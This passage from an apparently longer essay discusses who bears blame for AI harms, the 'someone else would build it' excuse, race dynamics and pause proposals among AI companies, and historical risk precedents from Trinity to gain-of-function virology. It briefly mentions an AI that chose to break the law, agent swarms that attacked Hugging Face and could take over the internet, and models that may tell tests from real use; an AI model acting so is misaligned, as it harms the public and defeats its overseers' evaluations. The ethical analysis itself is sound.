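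Adding the company reduced participants' ratings of the user, especially in the version where the user had asked only for money, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame one more without blaming another less. Even so, they seem to have treated blame as a fixed amount to be divided, though mainly among the humans.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found what looks like the opposite. In four studies, about 1,800 people read about a two-member bank team that had mishandled loans, without learning which member had made the mistake. They rated a human team member 7 to 14 points out of 100 more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was another human. They did so even when they had to imagine being that team member.

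The two sets of findings are compatible. Carro and Lagnado's participants knew that the AI had chosen to break the law, while participants in the bank studies did not know who had done what and assumed that the human had been more in control. After a real accident, the public may blame the AI if the company describes it as acting alone, and the nearest employee if the company describes it as part of a team.

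An AI system cannot pay damages, so a court has to place its share of the fault somewhere else. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied where that share goes by asking 199 Americans to act as jurors in two accident cases each and divide the fault between the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that deployed it. Of the 190 whose answers passed the checks in both, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

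Three participants had started with the same division in a case about a leaked manuscript, and moved the AI's 15% in three different ways.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer: company takes all of the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer: everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
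| Second answer: victim and user take more than their proportion | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the victim had lost $100,000 and the law reduced her compensation by her share of the fault, the last juror's change of mind would cost her $15,000.

How common such changes are depends on how much of the AI's share of blame the company should absorb. In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to victims or users, which is too much if the company should absorb all of it. If everyone's share should instead grow in proportion, victims or users received too much in only 27%. The lower figure is the fairer measure of bias, because a juror who keeps the same proportions has not shifted blame toward anyone in particular. The study concerned companies that deploy AI, which may not be the companies that developed it.

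These findings suggest an unattractive strategy for a company facing a jury. The company could call its AI autonomous, describe it as several separate parts, and hope that jurors who blame the machine will later shift some of that blame to other people. The victims' lawyers could respond by making sure the jury hears what the developer knew and which tests it skipped.

People's reactions cannot settle who deserves blame, partly because they change with details that should not matter. The user does the same thing in the first and last stories about the bank hack, so she cannot deserve 45 points of blame in one and 28 in the other just because someone described the AI more fully. Learning that the developer skipped its tests could rightly change how much people blame her, since it may show that she had reason to trust the product. Hindsight also distorts people's judgements after a disaster.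 Even if every juror agreed about Hazel, an inquiry would still have to find out who had read the researchers' log, who knew that the testers had lost four weeks, and who could have delayed the launch.

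## Does it excuse a developer that someone else would build it anyway?

Hazel's directors might tell an inquiry that delaying the launch would have saved nobody, because a rival was about to sell the same electricity companies a similar system with the same fault. Leaders of real AI companies sometimes reason this way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race to superintelligence because he believed it would happen without him. Häggström finds the same logic in Sam Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible".

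In its strongest form, the replaceability argument goes like this:

1. If this developer does not build powerful AI, other companies will build something at least as dangerous at about the same time.
2. So the public will face the same risk whatever this developer does, or a greater one if the other companies are less careful.
3. People can complain about an act only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
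4. So nobody can complain if this developer goes ahead.

Developers who argue like this often run together three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | In a developer's words | What it would show if true |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | "It will happen with or without us." | Taking part does no harm |
| Careful competitor | "We are safer than whoever would replace us." | Taking part is justified, and may even be a duty |
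| No choice | "Our rivals would ruin us if we slowed down." | Taking part may be wrong, but the developer has an excuse |

A developer can't consistently make both of the first two claims, because a company that makes the race safer does make a difference to it.

### George and the keener chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams published the best-known case of this kind in 1973, and the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"* retells it. George has a new doctorate in chemistry, but he is in poor health and has no job. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to find him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but the laboratory will carry on without him. If he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who would do the research more keenly.

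Williams says utilitarianism implies that George should take the job, in a passage quoted in Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams' "Against Utilitarianism"*. George's family would be better off, and the weapons would probably arrive later. Williams thought many people would doubt that this could be the right answer. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) gives his two objections. The first is that utilitarianism holds George responsible for what the other chemist would do. The second is that utilitarians can't keep their integrity, because they must be ready to drop their deepest commitments whenever dropping them would have better consequences.

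The point about integrity has little force against most heads of AI companies, who believe in what they are building. It matters more for a safety researcher who thinks the race is reckless and joins a company to make it slightly less so.

George also differs from a careful AI company in that he can do good by working slowly and discovering little. Dario Amodei wants Anthropic to influence its rivals by example, and he accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that this works better for a company in the lead, although "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic therefore has to do the dangerous work well if its example is to make that work safer.

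### What if the outcome really is fixed?

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) observed that most of us don't take the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously, yet anyone who judges decisions only by their consequences will find it hard to rebut.

Glover distinguished the excuse that someone else would do it anyway from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagined 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. The following week, each bandit takes a single bean from each of the 100 plates. No bandit makes a difference that any villager could notice, but the villagers go just as hungry. An engineer who contributes a thousandth of a dangerous system is like one of these bandits. The example doesn't answer a company that says the *whole* harm would have happened without it, so that excuse needs a separate reply.

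One answer is that the company may be wrong to think its participation makes no difference. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) explains Glover's idea of a spiral, in which an act that seems to make no difference does make some, for instance by encouraging others to take part. The history of the AI companies looks like a spiral. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI then led to the founding of Anthropic and later xAI. Each new company could say that the race was already under way, but its entry gave the others one more competitor to worry about.

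But suppose there is no spiral, and the outcome is fixed. A tanker driver agrees to dump chemicals in a reservoir, knowing that his employer would otherwise send a colleague to do it that afternoon. He doesn't want anyone to fall ill. The people who drink the water are no worse off than if he had refused, but they can surely complain about him as well as his employer, because he poisoned them. If so, step 3 of the replaceability argument is false.

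A consequentialist will ask what good the driver's refusal would do. Glover discussed this under the heading "the Solzhenitsyn principle", after the Russian novelist's view that lies may rule the world, but not through him. The worry is that people who live by this principle care more about their own innocence than about the victims. This is reasonable when the person refusing could reduce the harm by taking part, but less convincing when the worry is raised by someone who will make a fortune from joining in.

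Another problem with this excuse is that every competitor can use it. If five companies build a disastrous technology, each can truthfully say that the other four would have gone ahead without it. Either the excuse works for all five, and nobody is to blame, or it works for none. Häggström compares going ahead for this reason to always betraying one's partner in a prisoner's dilemma, and warns that explaining behaviour does not automatically excuse it. A defender could answer that the group did wrong but no single company did. Even on this view, the group could have stopped, so each company had a reason to try to arrange a joint halt.

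### Does a careful competitor make the race safer?

The careful-competitor claim can't excuse every company, because they can't all be more careful than one another. But when it is true, it is a much better defence than "it will happen anyway". Whether it is true depends on how the careful company affects the race.

Suppose a careful developer, Rowan, is deciding whether to join a race to build a very powerful AI system. The numbers are invented. If Rowan stays out, a rival will finish first with a system that has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If Rowan joins, it has a 40% chance of finishing first, and its system would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

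| | Risk if Rowan finishes first | Risk if a rival finishes first | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowan stays out | – | 20% | 20% |
| Rowan joins, and the race goes no faster | 10% | 20% | 16% |
| Rowan joins, and the faster race raises every risk by half | 15% | 30% | 24% |
| As above, but rivals copy Rowan's safeguards and cut their risk by a quarter | 15% | 22.5% | 19.5% |

Rowan should join if its entry doesn't change the speed of the race. But if its entry makes everyone hurry and cut their testing, Rowan can make things worse, even though it is twice as careful as anyone else. Joining does good only if the extra speed raises everyone's risk by less than a quarter, since 16% × 1.25 = 20%.

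Extra care by Rowan helps less than one might expect. Even if its system were perfectly safe, a rival would finish first 60% of the time, so the overall risk would be 12% if the race did not speed up. If a faster race made the rivals' systems two-thirds more dangerous, the whole benefit would disappear. Persuading rivals to copy its safeguards matters more, as the last row shows.

In the cases in the table, Rowan's decision to join changes the risk by up to four percentage points. If the catastrophe is human extinction, four points amount to 320 million expected deaths among people now alive. Rowan's founders would have to make this judgement without being able to measure any of the numbers, and they would profit from joining.

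Amodei relies on the last row of the table. His strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is for one company's good practices to spread to the rest. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do this. This is a plausible way for safeguards to spread, but the evidence comes from Amodei, who has a lot to gain if people believe it.

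The critical forum post *Was Anthropic that strategically incompetent* argues that the plan has failed. Anthropic at first intended not to advance the capabilities of the best models, but according to the post it gave that up with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. But the post also notes that Musk founded xAI in March 2023, before Anthropic had released any Claude model, so it would be hard to blame Claude for bringing that rival into the race.

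In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei himself argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. If a year or two matters that much, a company that has brought powerful AI forward by six months has done real harm, and its safeguards must do enough good to make up for it.

The same reasoning weakens the claim that one developer makes no difference. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A single American company that stopped would presumably delay powerful AI by less than that, but it would still cause some delay unless its rivals could replace its work immediately.

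### Does competition leave a developer no choice?

A bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint has an excuse, because we can't expect her to die for the bank's money. A developer that slows down may lose customers, investors and its best researchers. But businesses risk such losses all the time, and avoiding them here means risking other people's lives. Unlike the clerk, the company's leaders also chose to enter the race that puts them under this pressure.

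AI companies have slowed down when they thought they had to. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. Anthropic delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf argues that commercial ambition still comes first. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

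These pauses were short, however, and a company that stopped alone for several years would almost certainly lose its place. Whether that would be bad for anyone except its owners depends on who took over, which is the subject of the careful-competitor claim. Competitive pressure is therefore not a separate excuse for a company that could afford to stop.

Axios calls the race a "classic prisoner's dilemma". In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the others do, so no company can rely on another's promise to stop unless somebody enforces it. But at Davos in January 2026, when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, he answered "I think so", and Amodei said he would prefer that. If they meant it, each would stop once he was confident that the others would, so their situation is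 not a strict prisoner's dilemma and the main obstacle is trust.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) presents a mathematical model of this problem. Two firms develop a technology that becomes more profitable as it advances but may cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that stops can't start again, and the danger lasts until both have stopped. While the danger is small compared with the profit from going further, each firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does. Once the danger is large by that comparison, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does.

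The outcome then depends partly on how quickly each firm learns that the other has stopped. If they learn immediately, the race always ends by a certain point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and follow. If they learn very slowly, they may race until disaster strikes, although both would rather have stopped together. Learning sooner helps, but it also gives each firm a reason to wait for the other to stop first. If each firm thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops, they always race to disaster.

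The model has only two firms, and they care only about profit, so it is a poor guide to how the real race will end. It is still useful for identifying something a developer could do without stopping alone, which is to make it easier for rivals to check whether it has slowed down, for example by letting outside inspectors watch its training runs. A developer that keeps its training secret and then says nobody can trust anybody is helping to create the pressure it uses as an excuse.

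### The unilateralist's curse

Even developers who cared only about the common good would take too many risks if each relied on its own judgement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several people can each take a step that affects everyone, the step will happen if even one of them wrongly thinks it is a good idea.

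Suppose five groups are considering a dangerous step, such as letting an AI system redesign itself without supervision. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the step safe, and their errors are independent. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 41%. With ten groups it would be about 65%. If the groups all rely on the same tests, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the chance that at least one of the five goes ahead will be between 10% and 41%.

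The unilateralist's curse makes it more likely that someone will build a dangerous system, which seems to support the replaceability argument. But it also gives a developer a reason to distrust its own judgment. If four competent rivals have considered the same step and held back, a fifth that is inclined to go ahead should suspect that it is the one making a mistake.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. For instance, the groups could talk until they agree, or each could accept a majority decision even when it disagreed. The principle gives less protection if all the groups have the same bias. Five companies full of AI enthusiasts might agree on a step that most outside experts would call reckless, so some outsiders should take part in the decision. The principle is no objection to a company that wants to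 stop on its own, since one developer can expose everyone to a dangerous step but can't make the others stop.

### Must a developer seek a joint slowdown?

Suppose a trawler captain says he has to overfish because all the other captains do. We may well believe him if he votes for fishing quotas, but if he campaigns against them he has no excuse, because he is helping to preserve the conditions he complains about. Similarly, a developer that says it can't safely stop alone ought to support a joint slowdown. It should say publicly what limits it would accept, let others check that it keeps to them, and not lobby against rules that would also bind its rivals.

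Competition law may deter AI companies from cooperating even when cooperation would clearly make people safer (Felstead, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025), and it might prevent them from agreeing among themselves to pause (Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). This gives companies a reason to ask governments for help, but it doesn't justify doing nothing.

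On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, staff at the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among those who signed. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI is used to build better AI.

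The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thezvi prints the full text and says he thinks this restraint is why so many people signed. By a count he quotes, about 10% of the staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind signed. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. Nate Soares, the co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought the statement far too soft. He compared the people behind it to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge is merely dangerous or almost certain to collapse, and who announce that it "could help create dramatically better commutes" when anyone else would close it.

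Amodei went further on 12 September. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, had quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Amodei wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

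- each leading company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees;
- companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress;
- democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Altman agreed with Amodei within hours, and on 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

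By the end of November there were still no new laws, and Amodei published an outline of legislation. It would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans.

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. That seems to conflict with his statement in January that he would prefer a pause if every competitor joined it. The two positions are consistent if his main fear is a pause that China ignores. But he also argues that the benefits of AI are too great to postpone, which is harder to reconcile with preferring a pause that everyone joins.

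### Do these proposals serve the leading companies?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of complying, while businesses with many small custom models cannot. Terry (2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

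Sacks has a point about audits and risk assessments, which cost small companies proportionately more, though Congress could exempt small companies whose models pose little danger. His argument is weaker against limits on speed. These hold back the leading companies and give the others time to catch up, so a company that cared only about keeping its lead would have little reason to want them.

Karpf makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the September plan relied too much on the industry to regulate itself and that every part of it would benefit Anthropic. He doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent. If they earned a fifth as much as the employees beside them, they would eventually apply for jobs there, and if the industry's backers paid them as much as the employees, they would hardly be independent. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur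 Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to expose. Amodei's later call for legislation answers part of his complaint, since Karpf thinks bank supervision works because the government requires it, but it doesn't solve the problem of how to pay the evaluators.

A proposal can be right even if it benefits the person who makes it. But the sacrifices Anthropic and OpenAI make are better evidence than their essays of whether they have done what their excuse requires. A company gives up very little by calling for a law while Congress shows no sign of passing one. Anthropic gave something up when it accepted a six-week delay, and it also does so by letting outsiders watch its work. It would be more convincing if a company publicly promised to stop at a stated point, provided that named rivals agreed to do the same and inspectors could check.

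### Should working at an AI company carry a stigma?

Some people who fear extinction from AI want to shame those who build it. They argue that communities have always used disapproval to protect themselves, and that people who say a company is endangering every child on Earth will sound insincere if they stay friendly with its staff. They also think that a decade of polite persuasion has failed and that high salaries help employees ignore their doubts. Some would welcome back anyone who quit and spoke out.

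Other critics of the industry agree that the work is wrong but object to calling the workers evil. A person can do something terrible without being someone who would do terrible things elsewhere. The label also makes it harder for people to change their minds gradually, and it is a serious injustice if the accuser is wrong. Some employees who work on safety say they already take the risk seriously, and that comparisons with Nazi war criminals only make them less willing to talk.

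Stigma could weaken the replaceability argument. If able researchers were ashamed to work on powerful AI, a company that lost one would struggle to find another, and it would no longer be safe to assume that someone else would do the work. But shame works best on people with a conscience, so it might drive George out of the laboratory and leave the keener chemist in his place.

We can condemn a practice without condemning everyone in it equally. It is fair to tell an engineer that speeding up the race is wrong and to ask what she is doing to slow it down, but much less fair to assume that she is doing nothing. She may have joined to work on safety, or be one of the 1,224 people who signed the July statement. A chief executive who uses competition as an excuse while opposing every limit on it deserves harsher treatment, because he has more power to change the race and uses that power to keep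 it going.

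## What was asked of scientists who took comparable risks before?

The physicists who built the atomic bomb were also in a race, and they believed losing it to Nazi Germany would be a disaster. They still asked whether their work might kill everyone. Biologists and particle physicists have since faced similar questions about their experiments.

| Case | What people feared | Who checked | Who decided |
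|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic test, 1945 | An explosion that ignites the atmosphere | Physicists on the project, in secret | The project's leaders |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Engineered bacteria that spread disease | Biologists in the field | The same biologists, then a funding agency |
| Particle colliders, 1999–2008 | Particles or black holes that destroy the Earth | Physicists the laboratories chose | The laboratories and the governments behind them |
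| Enhanced viruses, from 2011 | A pandemic that starts with a laboratory accident | Virologists, epidemiologists and government panels | Mostly funding agencies |

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion would create temperatures never before reached on Earth. He wondered whether the heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release enough energy to fuse more, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Compton later recalled thinking it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind. Hans Bethe did the first calculations and found the reaction extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski then studied it in more detail.

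Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller argued in a report of August 1946 that a fire in the air can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the hot air loses it as radiation. They deliberately exaggerated the danger, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would fuse almost whenever they collided hard enough. Even then the losses always exceeded the gains, with the narrowest margin, about 1.6 to one, at roughly 100 billion degrees. To start a fire, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to about that temperature, and no bomb then planned could come close.

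They concluded less confidently that some more complicated kind of burning remained a "distant possibility", and they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. The report is dated 13 months after the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, so nobody ignored its advice. Häggström has the order wrong when he takes the call for further work as proof that the project's leaders went ahead without knowing that the test was safe. The leaders relied on the earlier calculations, and Bethe said that the possibility never crossed his mind at the test. James Conant, who helped oversee the project, expected a shorter flash and thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

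In an interview published in 1959, Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculations came out slightly lower. Given the world's population at the time, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. Kent could not see how anyone had calculated such a figure, since the 1946 report contains no probabilities. When he asked Bethe about it through an intermediary, Bethe replied that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. But Compton never corrected the interview, so he may have thought a risk of that size was just about acceptable.

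Ord gives the physicists credit for taking Teller's concern seriously, but he criticises how they checked it. Wartime secrecy prevented any outside review, and people who badly wanted a bomb had a motive to conclude that the test was safe. He suggests that the project could have assigned one group to make the strongest case against the test and another to work through the problem independently.

A later mistake supports him. In 1954 scientists from the same laboratory expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about five megatons, but it yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew. The scientists had spent longer on the yield calculation than on the one about the atmosphere, and they knew more about fusion by then.

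The race to build a bomb before the Nazis was also a weaker excuse in July 1945 than in 1942. Germany had surrendered in May, although the war against Japan continued.

Häggström compares Trinity with the release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI judged in its technical report that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and also called for more research. The wording closely resembles the physicists', but the evidence was different. The physicists feared one mechanism, which they could test against well-established laws, and their answer covered every bomb of the planned size. OpenAI had tests of a system that nobody fully understood, and it would need a new answer for each stronger model. The case for outside reviewers is therefore stronger for AI developers than it was for the physicists.

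### The biologists who paused

In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria that live in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in laboratory animals, and colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and give people cancer. Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause the most worrying kinds of recombinant DNA work, which joins genes from different organisms.

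Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume. They agreed to match the precautions to each experiment's danger. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments would have to wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into rules for the laboratories it funded. The NIH relaxed the rules as experience accumulated and nobody fell ill.

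In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003), the philosopher Heather Douglas praises both Asilomar and Bethe's calculation. In each case, she argues, scientists looked for the unintended consequences of their work and continued only after they had shown that the harm was nearly impossible or found ways to make it so.

Asilomar had critics in both politics and science. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed the pause and lifted it. The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, which made agreement easier but left out questions that mattered to the public. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the pause had been a mistake and the fears exaggerated.

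Watson's complaint depends partly on hindsight. In 1974 nobody knew that the bacteria would prove harmless, and a delay of several months was a modest sacrifice to find out how to handle them. Kennedy's complaint is harder to answer. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, found another way to decide. It halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and asked a panel of local residents, none of them molecular biologists, to study the matter. After months of hearings, the panel let the work proceed with some extra safeguards. This was much the same answer the scientists had reached, but people living near the laboratories had a much better reason to accept it because it came from fellow residents.

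People who want a pause in AI like the precedent of Asilomar best, because the researchers stopped before anything had gone wrong. But the researchers' task was easier than that of AI developers, since few laboratories could do the work and hardly anyone had yet invested money in it. They could also name the experiments that worried them, whereas an AI developer often learns what a model can do only after training it. The NIH rules did not bind companies that paid for their own research, a weakness that matters for AI as well.

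### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start a machine that would smash gold nuclei together at very high energies. Some people feared it might create a black hole, tip empty space into a new state that would destroy everything, or produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert the whole planet into more of itself. Brookhaven asked four physicists, Busza, Jaffe, Sandweiss and Wilczek, to investigate. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* found that established physics "firmly excluded" all three disasters and that there was no reason for delay.

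They also offered a reassurance that did not depend on theory. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. The Moon's survival puts an upper limit on the risk, but that limit varied greatly with their assumptions. According to Kent, they said in their first version that a limit of about one in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". A risk that high would mean hundreds of thousands of expected deaths, though the true risk could have been zero. After Kent objected, they removed the remark and declined to say what risk would be acceptable.

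Kent was more troubled that Brookhaven, as far as he knew, never sought approval again or told the public about the change. He understood that the government had approved the experiments partly because of the first version, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still pointed readers to the uncorrected text. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, by a second group, found the experiments safe "beyond reasonable doubt" but made a similar mistake. Kent points out that it described its results as showing that the collider could safely run for 500 million years, when they were consistent with a high probability of disaster at some point in that time.

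CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, faced the same fears about its much more powerful Large Hadron Collider. Its reviewers concluded in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) that there was "no basis for any concerns". Opponents sued, but judges dismissed their cases on jurisdictional grounds without ruling on the danger, as Johnson (2009) explains in *The Black Hole Case*. CERN has legal immunity in its host countries, Switzerland and France. A judge who did hear the case would struggle to find a neutral expert, because the people who understood the physics depended on it for their careers.

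### When the safety argument may be wrong

A CERN physicist once spoke of probabilities of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain in *Probing the Improbable* that nobody should accept such a number as the overall risk, because it assumes that the argument behind it is sound. The chance that the argument contains a mistake is usually much larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

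Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. You think there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then

(0.999 × 1 in a billion) + (1 in 1,000 × 1 in 1,000) ≈ 1 in a million.

The risk is 1,000 times what the report claimed, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

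Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. A guess of one in 1,000 for the chance of a serious flaw is at the low end of that range. One safety argument for the Brookhaven collider had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would add up to about 0.3%. The argument was flawed because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed the alternative. Two researchers repaired it in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, and their corrected limit on the risk was still reassuringly low. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) adds that advances in string theory later undermined one of Wilczek's reasons for thinking that colliders could not make black holes.

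The weak point in the calculation is the other guess, the risk if the argument is flawed. A bad proof that a machine is safe doesn't make the machine dangerous. If you put the chance of disaster given a flawed argument at one in a million, the overall risk is only two in a billion. Ord and colleagues accept that we have very little idea what this number should be, but they think that anyone who relies on a tiny value should argue for it. They also deny that their reasoning would forbid harmless acts such as dropping a pencil. Nobody can describe how a falling pencil would end the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

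The best protection against a flawed safety argument is to have several independent ones, because they would all have to be wrong at once. CERN's physicists had three arguments that a black hole made in their collider would not be dangerous. First, it should evaporate at once. Second, if it did not evaporate, it should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. Third, if it neither evaporated nor kept its charge, either it would grow too slowly to matter or similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

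AI developers have no evidence comparable to the cosmic rays, because nothing like their systems has occurred in nature. Their safety arguments are also newer and rely on tests that a model may be able to distinguish from real use. A company might put the risk from a new model at one in a million. But if there is a 10% chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is about one in 1,000. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company's confidence in its own safety argument matters less than how hard other people have tried to find flaws in it.

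### Making viruses more contagious

Colliders probably could not have destroyed the Earth, nor could nuclear bombs have ignited the atmosphere, but pandemics do happen, and people have caught dangerous diseases in laboratories. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus rarely spreads from person to person, but it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. They wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in the wild, so that the world would have earlier warning of a pandemic.

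In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to pause experiments that might make flu viruses more dangerous. The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted about a year. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at US government laboratories, the White House halted new funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS.

Two months later, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They used records from American high-security laboratories to estimate that there would be about two accidental infections a year for every 1,000 laboratories. They put the chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying these gives each laboratory a chance of between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 of causing a pandemic each year. Allowing for how many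 people such a virus might infect and kill, they estimated between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year. If ten laboratories did this work for ten years, the chance of causing a pandemic would be between 1% and 10%.

Fouchier replied in 2015 that the figures came from ordinary high-security laboratories and did not apply to his. His staff worked with sealed equipment, were vaccinated against the virus and would go into quarantine after an accident. He calculated that his laboratory would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years.

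He had a point about the extra precautions. The high end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range also assumes a virus that would kill over a billion people, although a virus may become less deadly as it adapts to spread. But his own number is the kind of estimate Ord and colleagues warn about. If there is even a 1% chance that he overlooked something, and the true risk in that case is Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, the overall risk is one in a million a year, or 33,000 times what he calculated. The stronger defence of his research is that it could prevent more deaths than it risks causing. Critics answer that scientists can learn much the same things from safer experiments, such as those on viral parts that cannot spread.

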